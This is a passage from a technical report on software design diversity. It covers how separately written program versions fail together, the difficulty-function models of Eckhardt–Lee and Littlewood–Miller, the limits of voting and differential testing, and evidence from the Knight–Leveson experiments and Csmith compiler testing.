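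Van der Meulen found that this holds only while programs fail often. As *p* falls, *c* falls more slowly than independence predicts, because the remaining faults are increasingly correlated. A gain of 100 is close to the gain expected under independence for programs that fail once in 100 runs, but only a hundredth of that expected for programs that fail once in 10,000.

Whether the gain keeps growing depends on which faults the developers remove. Littlewood and colleagues simulated a better development process by discarding the worst of Knight and Leveson's 27 versions one at a time and recalculating the gain.

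| Worst versions removed | One version, failures per million | Vote of three, failures per million | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 698 | 36.7 | 19 |
| 1 | 354 | 31.7 | 11 |
| 4 | 191 | 25.8 | 7 |
| 5 | 157 | 11.6 | 14 |
| 9 | 70 | 1.5 | 47 |
| 15 | 17 | 0.18 | 92 |

The first version removed was number 22, which had caused half of all the failures but had mostly failed alone. Removing it halved the average failure rate of a single version but barely helped the vote, which had already been masking most of those failures, so the gain from voting fell. The fifth removal more than halved the failure rate of the vote, so that version must have shared many failures with others still in the pool. The gain was highest near the end, but the last row is based on only about four joint failures.

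Overall, the gain in these data rose as the versions improved. The NASA table shows the reverse, with the smallest gains in the states where single versions were most reliable. The comparisons differ, however, because the NASA figures describe the same programs in easier and harder conditions. Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither experiment was designed to test how the gain changes with reliability, but in preliminary modelling they also found that dependence could move in either direction as reliability grew.

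Ordinary testing can raise or lower the dependence between versions. It raises dependence if, as Knight and Leveson suggested, it leaves shared misconceptions behind, but it can also lower dependence by catching shared faults. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes a system test of twenty versions that found 61 faults, of which seven (fewer than 12%) were positively correlated. At least one of the seven appeared in as many as 14 versions, but most were trivial and easy to detect. The two difficult ones both came from ambiguities in the specification.

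Voting can also be judged by the probability that the system never fails. Suppose that each version is fault-free with probability *q*, and that faulty versions always fail together. Bishop shows that the probability that a vote of three never fails is then *q*²(3 − 2*q*). At *q* = 0.5 this is also 0.5, so voting gains nothing. Six of Knight and Leveson's 27 versions never failed, which makes *q* about 22%, and the formula gives 12.6% for a group of three. On this pessimistic assumption, the vote is less likely than a single version to be free of failures.

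A comparison needs only one of the two versions to be fault-free. If each version is fault-free with probability *q*, the chance that at least one is fault-free is 1 − (1 − *q*)², which is 75% at *q* = 0.5 and about 40% for Knight and Leveson's versions. Comparing two mediocre programs can therefore be useful even when voting among three is not.

### Three versions or one better one

In a 1997 article in *IEEE Software*, Les Hatton, who had earlier compared commercial packages for processing seismic data, argued for spending a development budget on several versions of a program rather than one. According to Littlewood and colleagues, he accepted that versions fail together more often than they would by chance, but argued that three versions of ordinary quality would still be more reliable than one state-of-the-art program built with the same effort, and that this advantage would grow as the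 reliability target rose.

If a vote of three is 19 times as reliable as one version, as in Knight and Leveson's data, a team that spends three times as much on a single program must make it more than 19 times as reliable to do better. If the vote is only four times as reliable, as in the NASA experiment, the team needs only to improve its program more than fourfold. Littlewood and colleagues therefore reject Hatton's general conclusion. A project can't tell whether three versions or one better version is the right choice without knowing how dependent its versions will be and how that dependence will change as they improve.

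In 2001, also in *IEEE Software*, Lui Sha reached almost the opposite conclusion from Hatton. According to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Sha asked whether to spend a fixed amount of time and money on one implementation or on three that vote, and his answer was almost always one. The post itself argues that even a small probability of correlated faults removes much of the possible gain from using several versions, so other kinds of fault tolerance are better value.

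None of the experiments described here tests this claim directly. To do so, researchers would have to give one team the whole budget and three other teams a third of it each, and repeat this often enough to average out the differences between teams. In the NASA and Knight–Leveson experiments, every team did the same job. Comparing their results is enough to measure the dependence between failures and the gain from voting, but not what a better-funded team would have achieved.

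Cost is less of a problem for differential testing, because the tester often compares programs that other people have already paid for. Van der Meulen describes a study in which Ilir Gashi took bug reports from four database products and checked whether the same bugs caused failures in the others. Very few affected more than one product, and none affected more than two. Many of the failures were wrong behavior without a crash, which is hard to detect without a comparison. The results are encouraging for a tester who has several databases to compare, but reported bugs tend to leave out the mistakes that nobody noticed because every product made them.

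## Why programs written separately fail together

Programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, even when the teams share no code and make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for an idealized case in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. The proof depends on some inputs being harder than others. If one program gets an input wrong, the input is probably a hard one, so a second program is more likely to get it wrong too.

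### The difficulty of an input

In the model, writing a program and running it are both random draws. Each program that a team might write from a given specification has its own probability, and building a version means drawing one of these programs. Building two versions separately means making two independent draws. Running a version means drawing an input, with a probability that reflects how often that input occurs in use.

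Littlewood (1996) points out in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that a finished program either always fails on a given input or never does. The uncertainty is in which program the team will write. Eckhardt and Lee's model therefore assigns each input *x* a probability θ(*x*) that a randomly chosen version fails on it. They called θ the intensity of coincident errors, and later researchers call it the *difficulty function*.

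In the one-page file format from the first section, a parser must reject a record with surplus bytes. Suppose one team in ten would forget this check, and no team would make any other mistake. Then θ is 0.1 for a record that declares length 3 and contains "cats", and 0 for one that declares length 3 and contains "cat". θ depends on how the teams work as well as on the input. If the specification had a bold warning about surplus bytes, fewer teams would forget the check, and θ would fall for the "cats" record.

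### From one version to two

Let X be a randomly chosen input, and let E[ ] stand for the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. A randomly chosen version fails on a random input with probability:

*p* = E[θ(X)]

Now fix the input at *x* and draw two versions, A and B. Each fails with probability θ(*x*). Finding out that A failed says nothing new about B, because the input is already known and the teams worked separately. So on this one input the failures are independent:

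P(A and B both fail on *x*) = θ(*x*)²

In the parser example, both versions mishandle the "cats" record with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

In use, nobody knows which input will come next, so the joint failure probability is the average of θ(*x*)² over all the inputs:

P(A and B both fail) = E[θ(X)²]

The average of the squares is usually larger than the square of the average. The difference between them is the variance of θ, so the formula becomes:

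P(A and B both fail) = *p*² + Var(θ(X))

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be *p*², with no variance term. The variance of θ is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every input that can occur. Two randomly chosen versions therefore fail independently only if all inputs are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

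They used coins to show why the result is unsurprising. Suppose two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the conditions are equally common. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if they were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. The actual rate is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26%. It is higher because the same condition affects both coins, even though neither coin affects the other.

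Dividing the joint failure probability by *p* gives the probability that B fails on an input where A has failed:

P(B fails, given that A failed) = *p* + Var(θ(X)) / *p*

Littlewood explains the extra term with the example of a computer-controlled aircraft. Landing in severe wind shear is harder to program correctly than level flight in perfect conditions, so a failure suggests that the program was facing a hard case like wind shear. R. P. Hughes published a similar model for hardware in 1987, apparently without knowing of Eckhardt and Lee's. If one of two identical cooling pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably harsh, and the other pump is more likely to fail too.

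This also explains why unrelated faults caused joint failures, which had puzzled Knight and Leveson. θ(*x*) is the proportion of versions that fail on *x* for any reason, so it can be high for an input such as three radar echoes in a straight line even though the programs contain different mistakes.

### A worked example

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that a randomly chosen version fails on each of these with probability θ = 0.1, and that no version ever fails on the rest. A randomly chosen version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or once in 1,000 inputs. If two versions failed independently, they would fail together once in a million inputs. The true probability is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 inputs, a hundred times higher. When the first version fails, the input must be one of the hard 1%, so the second version fails 10% of the time.

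The next table spreads the same failure rate over more or fewer inputs.

| Hard inputs | θ on the hard inputs | One version fails, per million | Both fail, per million | Second fails when first has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

A tester who measures only the failure rate of single versions cannot tell these four cases apart. In the last case, every team gets the hard inputs wrong, so adding a second version does not help.

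Extra versions also help less than they would if failures were independent. The probability that all N versions fail is the average of θ(X)^N. In the worked example, each additional version divides this probability by ten, compared with a thousand under independence.

Eckhardt and Lee worked through an example in which difficulty varies more gradually across inputs. About 99% of inputs cause no failures in any version. On the others, between 1% and 10% of versions fail, and the harder inputs are rarer. A single version fails about twice in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five such versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Under their model, the vote needs seventeen versions to fail that rarely.

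Adding versions can make voting worse. If 60% of possible programs fail on some input (θ = 0.6), a larger group is more likely to contain a wrong majority. Comparison doesn't have this problem, because the probability that all the versions fail falls as the group grows, unless θ = 1. But it can fall slowly, and at θ = 0.6 five versions still all fail about 8% of the time.

If a tester in the worked example generates only hard inputs, each version fails on 10% of the tests instead of 0.1%, so the tester sees failures a hundred times as often. The versions now fail independently because the inputs are all equally hard. But when one version fails, the other still fails 10% of the time, as before. Independence doesn't lower the proportion of shared failures here, because that proportion depends on how hard the failing inputs are.

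Researchers have measured θ for a few small programs. *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function* (Bishop and Strigini, 2014) uses results from about 3,000 first versions of a simple program with two inputs. Depending on the input, between 10% and 23% of the versions failed. For a range this narrow, the paper's formula shows that the joint failure rate is at most about 17% higher than it would be under independence, whatever the mix of inputs. This fits van der Meulen's finding that unreliable programs fail almost independently. Dependence becomes severe when θ falls close to zero on most inputs but not all.

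### Two different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams draw from the same collection of programs with the same probabilities. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different development methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method makes some programs more likely and others less likely, so each has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. On a fixed input *x*, the versions still fail independently, with joint probability θ_A(*x*)θ_B(*x*). Averaging over random inputs gives:

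P(A and B both fail) = *p*_A *p*_B + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X))

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if they tend to be easy for the other, and the versions then fail together less often than independence predicts. If the methods are the same, the covariance equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

In the worked example, suppose the second method also has θ = 0.1 on its hard inputs, but these are a different 1% of inputs. No input is hard for both methods, so the two versions never fail together. The covariance is −0.000001, which cancels *p*_A *p*_B. The hard inputs of real methods probably overlap somewhat.

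| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both fail, per million | B fails when A has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 50 | 5% |
| 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% |

The 1% row is the case of independence, because if B's hard inputs were scattered at random, they would include 1% of A's. For two methods to do better than independence, their hard inputs must overlap less than they would by chance. But a second method is still useful with much more overlap. If it avoids half of the first method's hard inputs, it halves the joint failures.

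There is little evidence for negative covariance. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight–Leveson data and a negative one in an experiment by Knight and Ammann that planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived and see no way at present to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project.

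Using two methods can still help when the covariance is positive. The square of θ_A(*x*) − θ_B(*x*) is never negative, so θ_A(*x*)θ_B(*x*) is at most the average of θ_A(*x*)² and θ_B(*x*)². The joint failure rate of one A version and one B version is therefore at most the average of the rates for a pair of A versions and a pair of B versions. If those two rates are equal, mixing the methods can't make joint failure more likely.

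Mixing methods can make joint failures more likely if one method is much worse. Suppose method B's versions fail on 20% of inputs, and every input is equally hard for them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) note in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* that two programs fail independently if difficulty is constant for either one, however it varies for the other. An A version and a B version therefore fail independently, and they fail together with probability 0.001 × 0.2, or on two in 10,000 inputs. Two A versions fail together on only one in 10,000, even though their failures are strongly dependent.

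These results concern pairs where one right answer is enough. Littlewood and Miller found no similarly simple rule for a majority vote of three. Suppose that three small groups of inputs each make up 0.1% of the total. Every A version fails on groups 1 and 2, every B version on groups 2 and 3, and every C version on groups 1 and 3, so each version fails on 0.2% of inputs. A vote among A, B and C is wrong on all three groups, or 0.3% of inputs, while a vote among three A versions is wrong on only 0.2%. The mixture is far better for testing, because on every input at least one of A, B and C is right. Comparing them therefore exposes every failure, while comparing three A versions exposes none.

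### Failures that a comparison misses

Eckhardt and Lee counted every joint failure, whether or not the wrong outputs matched. Comparing outputs misses a joint failure only when the wrong outputs match, so the formula needs another factor for differential testing. The extension below is this report's own, not part of Eckhardt and Lee's or Littlewood and Miller's model.

Let *c*(*x*) be the probability that two versions give the same wrong output on *x*, given that both fail on it. Then for two versions built by the same method:

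P(silent failure) = E[θ(X)² *c*(X)]

For two methods, θ_A(X)θ_B(X) replaces θ(X)², and *c* becomes the probability that an A version and a B version give the same output when both are wrong. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) uses the two extremes of *c* as limiting cases. If coincident failures never give identical outputs, *c* is 0 and comparison detects every failure. If they always do, *c* is 1 and every joint failure goes undetected.

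The value of *c*(*x*) depends on how the wrong outputs are distributed. Suppose that, of the parsers that mishandle the "cats" record, 80% return "cat" and 20% return "cats". Two of them return the same output with probability *c* = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If 1% of records have surplus bytes and one team in ten gets them wrong, two parsers fail together 100 times in a million records. Their outputs match in 68 of those cases, and a comparison detects a difference in the other 32.

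If the output is a single yes or no, only one wrong answer is possible, so *c* = 1 and every joint failure is silent. A tester can create the same situation by discarding information. If the tester compares only whether the two parsers accepted the record, "cat" and "cats" both count as "accepted", and all 100 joint failures are silent.

A 32-bit output has more than four billion possible wrong values, so if failing versions produced them at random, two would almost never match. But programs with the same fault tend to produce the same wrong value. If half of the failing versions share a mistake that gives one particular answer, *c* is at least 0.5² = 0.25, however long the output is.

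Multiplying the joint failure rate by an average of *c* over the hard inputs can badly underestimate the rate of silent failures. Suppose half of the hard inputs involve a common misconception, with θ = 0.18 and *c* = 1, and on the other half versions fail for scattered reasons, with θ = 0.02 and *c* = 0. The average of *c* is 0.5, and a single version still fails once in 1,000 inputs. Two versions fail together on 164 inputs in a million, so the average predicts 82 silent failures, but there are 162. The estimate is too low because most joint failures happen where θ is high, and a misconception that makes θ high can also make the wrong answers match.

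### Average pairs and actual pairs

The formulas so far give the average over all the pairs of versions that teams might write, but a project has only one pair. In the parser example, on average one pair in a hundred has the fault in both programs, and those two programs fail together on every record with surplus bytes. The other 99 pairs never fail together. No actual pair has the average joint failure rate of one in 10,000.

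The same difficulty function can arise in a different way. Suppose every program failed on its own random tenth of the hard inputs. θ would be unchanged, but now nearly every pair would fail together on about one input in 10,000. Littlewood and Miller showed that inputs and programs play matching roles in the model. θ(*x*) averages over programs for one input, and averaging over inputs instead gives the failure rate of one program. In this second case every program fails on 0.1% of inputs, whereas in the first case one program in ten fails on 1% and the rest never fail.

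A pair of programs may therefore fail together less often than the model's average without contradicting the model. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular versions may fail on entirely separate inputs. They compare treating this as evidence against the model to calling a coin biased after two tosses both come up heads. Bishop and Strigini add that the average joint failure rate can exceed *p*² even if most pairs show no positive dependence.

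For two finished programs, the formula has the same form as Littlewood and Miller's, except that θ_A and θ_B become functions equal to 1 on inputs where the corresponding program fails and 0 elsewhere. This version is exact but of little use, because it requires knowing every input on which each program fails, and a team with that knowledge would fix the programs.

In *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, Popov and Strigini (1998) turned from average pairs of programs to specific ones. They considered how failure rates, which testers can measure, vary between classes of input, such as the operating modes of a machine. With two other researchers, they later used this approach to derive upper and lower limits on a pair's joint failure rate in *Estimating Bounds on the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (2003).

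Suppose half of all inputs are short records and half are long ones. Testing shows that program A fails on 1,000 of every million short records and 100 of every million long ones, and that program B does the reverse. Each fails on 550 inputs in a million overall, so from the overall rates we can conclude only that they fail together on at most 550 in a million. Within each class, though, they can't fail together more often than the better program fails. That limit is 100 in a million for both classes, so the overall limit falls to 100 in a million.

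A lower limit on the joint failure rate requires the assumption that, within a class of inputs, the programs fail together at least as often as chance predicts. Littlewood and colleagues expect this because inputs of the same class should pose similar problems to both teams. In the example, the lower limit is 0.1 joint failures per million inputs. Multiplying the overall failure rates gives 0.3, so these programs may fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If both programs were weak on the same class, the lower limit would be higher than the product of the overall rates. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that a regulator could refuse any claim of a joint failure rate below the lower limit.

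The assumption can be false. If a tester had put all the sensor states of the Hong Kong experiment into one class, the assumption would have been false for versions 22 and 29, which never failed together.

### What a project doesn't know

Estimating θ(*x*) for a single input takes many versions of the same program. Experiments and contest archives can supply them, but an industrial project has two or three. Bishop and Strigini say there is currently no credible way to estimate the difficulty function for a specific safety application. They suggest possible starting points, such as the complexity of the code that handles each kind of input, but note that more complex code may also be checked more carefully.

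If the highest value of θ on any input is θ_max, the probability that two versions fail together is at most θ_max × *p*. The worked example reaches this limit because every failure there occurs on an input with θ = 0.1. With no information about θ, the limit is *p*, so a second version may bring no improvement.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues studied a nuclear reactor protection system with two channels, either of which can respond to an emergency. One channel contains software and the other only hardware. Engineers could estimate how likely the hardware was to fail in each of fewer than twenty types of emergency, but for the software they had only an overall failure rate. The researchers therefore assumed the worst case, assigning as many of the software's failures as possible to the type of emergency in which the hardware-only channel was weakest, then to the next weakest, until they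 had used up the software's failure rate. This gave a cautious upper limit on the probability that both channels fail, provided that they fail independently within each type of emergency.

The basic model also assumes that nothing links the two versions after the teams have written them. Popov and Littlewood show that this assumption fails if both teams use the same test suite. Suppose that half of all possible test suites contain a record with surplus bytes, and that a parser team that runs such a suite always finds and fixes the missing check. If each team draws its own suite, the probability that both finished parsers mishandle a record with surplus bytes is (0.5 × 0.1)², or 0.25%. If the teams share a suite, either both get the record or neither does, and the probability is 0.5 × 0.1², or 0.5%. Sharing the suite doubles the probability of joint failure, although each parser is as reliable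 as before.

Popov and Littlewood suggest that sending every team the same clarification of the specification, as in the Iowa–Rockwell project, has a similar effect. A correct clarification removes the same faults from every version, but a mistaken one can put the same fault into all of them, which raises θ to 1 on the inputs that fault affects.

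## Bugs that comparison cannot report

Shared difficulty explains why separately written programs fail together, but a tester can also miss a bug that only one program has, because testers don't compare everything a program does. A tester records some of its behavior, such as the text it prints, and then removes differences that don't matter, such as the time of day in a log line, a step called normalization.

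Let A(*x*), B(*x*) and C(*x*) stand for everything that three versions do when given the input *x*, and let *g* stand for recording and normalizing. The differential oracle is silent on *x* exactly when:

*g*(A(*x*)) = *g*(B(*x*)) = *g*(C(*x*))

A test run reports no difference when this holds for every input the tester tried. A bug can therefore go unreported because the versions behave alike, because *g* discards the difference between them, or because the tester never tried an input that exposes the difference.

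### The same wrong behavior

Suppose three programs check the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and all three ignore the expiry date. A thief with an expired certificate and its key can impersonate the website to users of any of them. Because all three programs make the same mistake on every expired certificate, comparing their answers doesn't reveal the bug, however many certificates a tester tries.

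Versions can also agree because they all follow a bad specification. Suppose a login protocol requires servers to answer "unknown user" if the name is not registered and "wrong password" if it is registered but the password is wrong. An attacker with a list of e-mail addresses can then find out which ones have accounts. Each server does what the specification requires, so none of them has a fault.

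More test inputs don't reveal the bug in either case, but another implementation might. A fourth certificate checker would expose the bug in the other three if it checked the expiry date. A fourth login server would expose the leak only if it broke the specification, and the tester would probably report that server as the one with the bug.

### Behavior that nobody compares

Some programs check a password one character at a time and stop at the first mismatch. They give the right answer but take slightly longer when the first few characters are correct, so an attacker who times many attempts can work out the password piece by piece. A tester who compares only the answers won't notice, even if all the other versions take the same time for every attempt. The same tester would miss a version that uses far too much memory, or one that displays "logged out" but leaves the session open.

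Compiler testers often compare only a small part of what a program does. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, which generates random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its non-pointer global variables, and testers compare the checksums across compilers. This is good at exposing wrong calculations, but it does not show what remains in memory. For example, a program may overwrite a password after using it. Compilers sometimes delete that step, because the program never reads the memory again and the C standard lets them drop work that cannot affect the result. The password then stays in memory for an attacker to find, but the checksum is the same and the compiler has not violated the standard.

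Normalization can remove a difference that the tester recorded. Suppose two decryption libraries both reject altered messages. One always reports "invalid message", while the other reports "bad padding" or "bad signature", depending on which check failed. With some older encryption methods, an attacker who can tell these two errors apart can decrypt a message by sending altered copies and watching the replies. If the tester converts every error to "rejected", the libraries' results match. This conversion is reasonable because libraries word their errors differently, so comparing the wording would flag almost every rejected message.

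As the parser example showed, different wrong answers also match if the tester records only "accepted" or "rejected". McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, modeled voting among programs with few possible outputs and distinguished agreement from correctness. The distinction matters even if failures are independent. If two programs are each wrong on 10% of inputs and can output only yes or no, about one in 82 of their agreements is wrong. With a thousand equally likely wrong answers, the rate falls to about one in 81,000.

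### Inputs and features out of reach

In 2011, Csmith generated programs without strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation. If one compiler mishandled strings and dropped a length check that protects against an attack, Csmith could run for years without finding the bug, even though one suitable program would make the compilers disagree.

*Finding Missed Code Size Optimizations in Compilers using LLMs* (2025) describes a real bug of this type. The GCC compiler could not work out that a certain C++ function always returns the same one-element list, so it produced larger code than the Clang compiler did. According to the paper, the random program generator Csmith could not have found this bug because it doesn't generate C++ code that calls the standard library. The researchers needed both a new source of inputs, which they got by using a language model to alter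 test programs, and a new property to compare, which was the size of the compiled code.

A comparison needs at least two implementations that can handle the input. Suppose only one library supports a new way of resuming an interrupted secure connection, and a bug lets an attacker resume another user's connection. The other libraries reject the request because they don't support the feature, so the tester dismisses the difference as expected.

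*RVISmith* (2025) encountered this problem with compilers for RISC-V, an open processor design. It generates C programs that call the functions for using the processor's vector instructions. Many of these programs failed to compile with version 17 of LLVM, which lacked some of the standard functions. A tester can still compare one compiler with itself at different optimization settings, as *RVISmith* does. This exposes bugs that appear at only some settings, but not those that appear at all of them.

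### Correct programs that disagree

Testers adjust *g* to remove false alarms, some of which can occur even when the programs are correct. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that when versions make decisions by comparing numbers of limited precision, nobody can guarantee that they will make the same decisions.

Suppose a medical pump has to give doses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 units, and must refuse if the total exceeds 0.6. Computers usually store such fractions in binary, which cannot represent them exactly. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, a program that first adds 0.1 and 0.2 gets a total of 0.6000000000000001 and refuses. A program that first adds 0.2 and 0.3 gets 0.6 and gives the doses. Neither programmer has made a mistake unless the specification gives the order of addition.

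The programmers could agree on a tolerance and have the pump refuse only totals above 0.601. Both programs would then give these doses, but the same disagreement could occur for doses that add up to 0.601. Any rule that accepts some numbers and refuses others has a cutoff, and two correct calculations can fall on opposite sides of it.

Two programs whose totals differ only in the sixteenth decimal place can produce opposite outputs, with one giving the drug and the other sounding an alarm. A voter has no sound way to choose between them. In *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications correctly resulting in multiple solutions*, Pullum lists the consistent comparison problem as one of several reasons why correct programs may give different results, and considers the lack of ways to handle such results one of the main limits on the practical use of N-version programming.

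Ignoring disagreements when the total is close to the limit is easier, but it hides real bugs, because programmers often make mistakes at limits. One version might refuse a total of exactly 0.6, which the specification allows, and another might have the limit mistyped as 0.6004. A tester who ignores every disagreement between 0.599 and 0.601 misses both bugs. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, the four programs that compared cosines instead of angles failed only near 0 and 180 degrees, so a rule that ignored borderline angles would probably have hidden that fault in all of them.

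Tolerances on the outputs themselves carry a similar risk. Suppose a tester treats two payments as equal if they differ by less than a cent. A dishonest programmer changes one version to divert 0.4 cents from each payment to his own account. Every comparison passes, and at a million payments a day he steals $4,000 daily. Comparing the two versions' daily totals would expose the theft.

A tolerance hides fewer bugs if the tester sets it according to how large the rounding errors can be. In the pump example, a tolerance of 0.001 is about ten trillion times larger than the rounding error that caused the disagreement.

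### When the odd one out is right

Sometimes a comparison reveals a real bug, but the tester trusts the majority and blames the wrong program. For example, if parsers A and B both return "cat" for the record containing "cats", the tester blames parser C, which correctly returns "cats".

The difficulty function gives the frequency of this mistake. Suppose each of three versions fails on an input with probability θ, and that failing versions always give the same wrong output. The tester sees a difference only if exactly one version fails, which has probability 3θ(1 − θ)², or if exactly two fail, which has probability 3θ²(1 − θ). The odd one out is right when two fail, so its share of the reported differences is:

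3θ²(1 − θ) / [3θ(1 − θ)² + 3θ²(1 − θ)] = θ

The majority is wrong in one out of ten reported differences on an input that one team in ten gets wrong, and in four out of ten on an input that four teams in ten get wrong. Assuming the minority is wrong is therefore least reliable on the hardest inputs, where testers most need guidance.

Such a mistake can do more damage than an ignored alarm. If team C accepts the verdict and removes its check for surplus bytes, all three parsers will agree and later comparisons won't reveal the bug.

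The majority can also prevail because the specification changes to match it. John Regehr, one of Csmith's makers, gives an example in a blog post on N-version programming. In ordinary arithmetic, dividing the most negative integer a computer can store by −1 leaves no remainder. Regehr read the 1999 C standard as requiring that result, but most compilers treated the operation as undefined, so a program that performed it could do anything. The next version of the standard was going to make the operation explicitly undefined. A compiler that followed the old text would have disagreed with most others, and programmers who relied on that text would have lost their guarantee.

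Csmith's developers checked by hand each program that made compilers disagree, and say they would have noticed a wrong majority at that stage. Without this slow work, a tester has only the majority vote to judge which output is correct.

### What repeated comparison removes

In back-to-back testing, a team repeatedly runs its own two versions of a program on the same inputs and fixes whichever is wrong when they differ. Vouk (1990), in *Using Back-to-Back Testing for a Regression Test and Porting*, studied it as a way to check changes to existing software. The comparison misses bugs that a new release has inherited from the old one, but this does not matter if the tester only wants to know whether the two behave the same.

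Shared faults matter if the tester wants to find all the bugs, because fixing the differences between versions can leave those faults in place. Suppose two programs each fail on 1,000 of every million inputs, and that on 100 of these both give the same wrong answer. If every fix removes only failures that one program has alone, both programs will still give the same wrong answer on those 100 inputs, and comparing their outputs will not reveal the error.

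| Stage | Each program fails, per million | Both give the same wrong answer, per million | Reported differences, per million | B is wrong when A is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 1,000 | 100 | 1,800 | 10% |
| 90% of lone failures fixed | 190 | 100 | 180 | 53% |
| All lone failures fixed | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

The number of differences falls to zero and each program becomes ten times as reliable, but all 100 shared failures remain. Comparison exposed nine out of ten of A's failures at the start and now exposes none, so agreement between the programs is no longer evidence that either is right.

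The last row is the worst case that Popov and Littlewood describe. They conclude that if coincident failures always give identical outputs, back-to-back testing makes the individual versions more reliable but not the pair, which fails only when both versions do. After exhaustive testing, the two versions fail on exactly the same inputs, so the pair is no more reliable than either version alone.

In their best case, the wrong outputs never match, so comparison works as well as a perfect oracle. Some dependence remains even so, because both versions have run the same tests. Let ξ(*x*, T) be the probability that a randomly chosen version still fails on *x* after testing with the suite T, and let ζ(*x*) be the average of this over all the suites that the team might have used. Popov and Littlewood show that:

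P(both fail on *x* after the same tests) = ζ(*x*)² + Var(ξ(*x*, T))

If each version had its own randomly chosen suite, the probability of joint failure would be ζ(*x*)² alone. In the parser example, both terms are 0.25%, so sharing a suite doubled that probability.

A team with a separate oracle can avoid the variance term by giving each version different tests, although Popov and Littlewood don't always recommend this. If tests take a lot of work to write but little to run, running all of them on both versions usually finds enough extra faults to make up for the lost diversity. A team that relies on back-to-back testing must give both versions the same inputs, because otherwise it can't compare their outputs.

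Real projects should fall between the two cases, partly because the worst case assumes that no fix ever removes a shared failure, whereas a fix usually repairs every input that the fault affects. Suppose parser A never checks for surplus bytes, while parser B checks but misses a surplus byte if its value is zero. Both wrongly return "cat" for a record that declares length 3 and contains "cat" followed by a zero byte. If the record contains "cats" instead, only B rejects it, and the difference reveals A's fault. When team A adds the missing check, parser A also rejects the record with the zero byte, and the next comparison on that record exposes B's fault.

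Susan Brilliant and John Knight examined how often faults overlap in this partial way, in a preliminary report that Knight submitted to NASA in 1987. The many joint failures among the 27 launch interceptor programs had at first convinced them that comparison would be a dangerous way to test critical software. Examining individual faults, however, they found that two faults very rarely had identical failure behavior. Much more often, two faults caused identical failures on some inputs, and each also caused failures of its own on others. They concluded that comparison testing deserved further study, and modeled how long it takes to reveal a fault that partly overlaps with another. Brilliant, Knight and Ammann returned to the subject in *On the performance of software testing using multiple versions* (1990).

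Suppose a fault makes one version fail one random test in 10,000, and the other version gives the same wrong answer in a proportion *r* of those failures. Comparison then exposes the fault on average once every 10,000/(1 − *r*) tests.

| Share of the fault's failures that the other version hides | Average number of tests before comparison exposes the fault |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 |
| 50% | 20,000 |
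| 90% | 100,000 |
| 99% | 1,000,000 |
| 100% | never |

When tests are automatic and quick to run, even a 90% overlap between two versions' failures mainly means using more computer time. A complete overlap is far more serious, and the Knight–Leveson data contain at least one possible case, because version 20 failed whenever version 8 did. If their wrong answers matched, comparing the two versions alone could never have exposed version 8's fault. But version 20 also failed on at least two inputs that version 8 got right. A tester might have found version 20's fault through one of those inputs, and if the fix also corrected its answers where both versions had failed, comparison would then have exposed version 8's fault. However, a tester could easily miss two inputs in a million.

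### Compilers that did not share wrong answers

The best evidence that identical wrong outputs can be rare in practice comes from C compilers. Using Csmith, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams over three years, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid programs. Yet they write that they had "not seen even two unrelated compilers produce the same incorrect output" for a Csmith test. They contrast this with the Knight–Leveson result and say that Csmith had given no evidence of correlated failures among unrelated C compilers.

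Yang and colleagues had never seen two unrelated compilers agree on a wrong answer, but they could have seen this only in tests on which the compilers disagreed. If GCC and a commercial compiler had given the same wrong answer while LLVM gave the right one, the hand check would have revealed it. If all the compilers had given the same wrong answer, the test would have passed and nobody would have looked at it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this as an inherent limitation of differential testing without an oracle, but think such cases unlikely because they had not seen even two unrelated compilers share an error. That inference is reasonable, since a mistake common enough to affect every compiler would probably sometimes affect only some of them.

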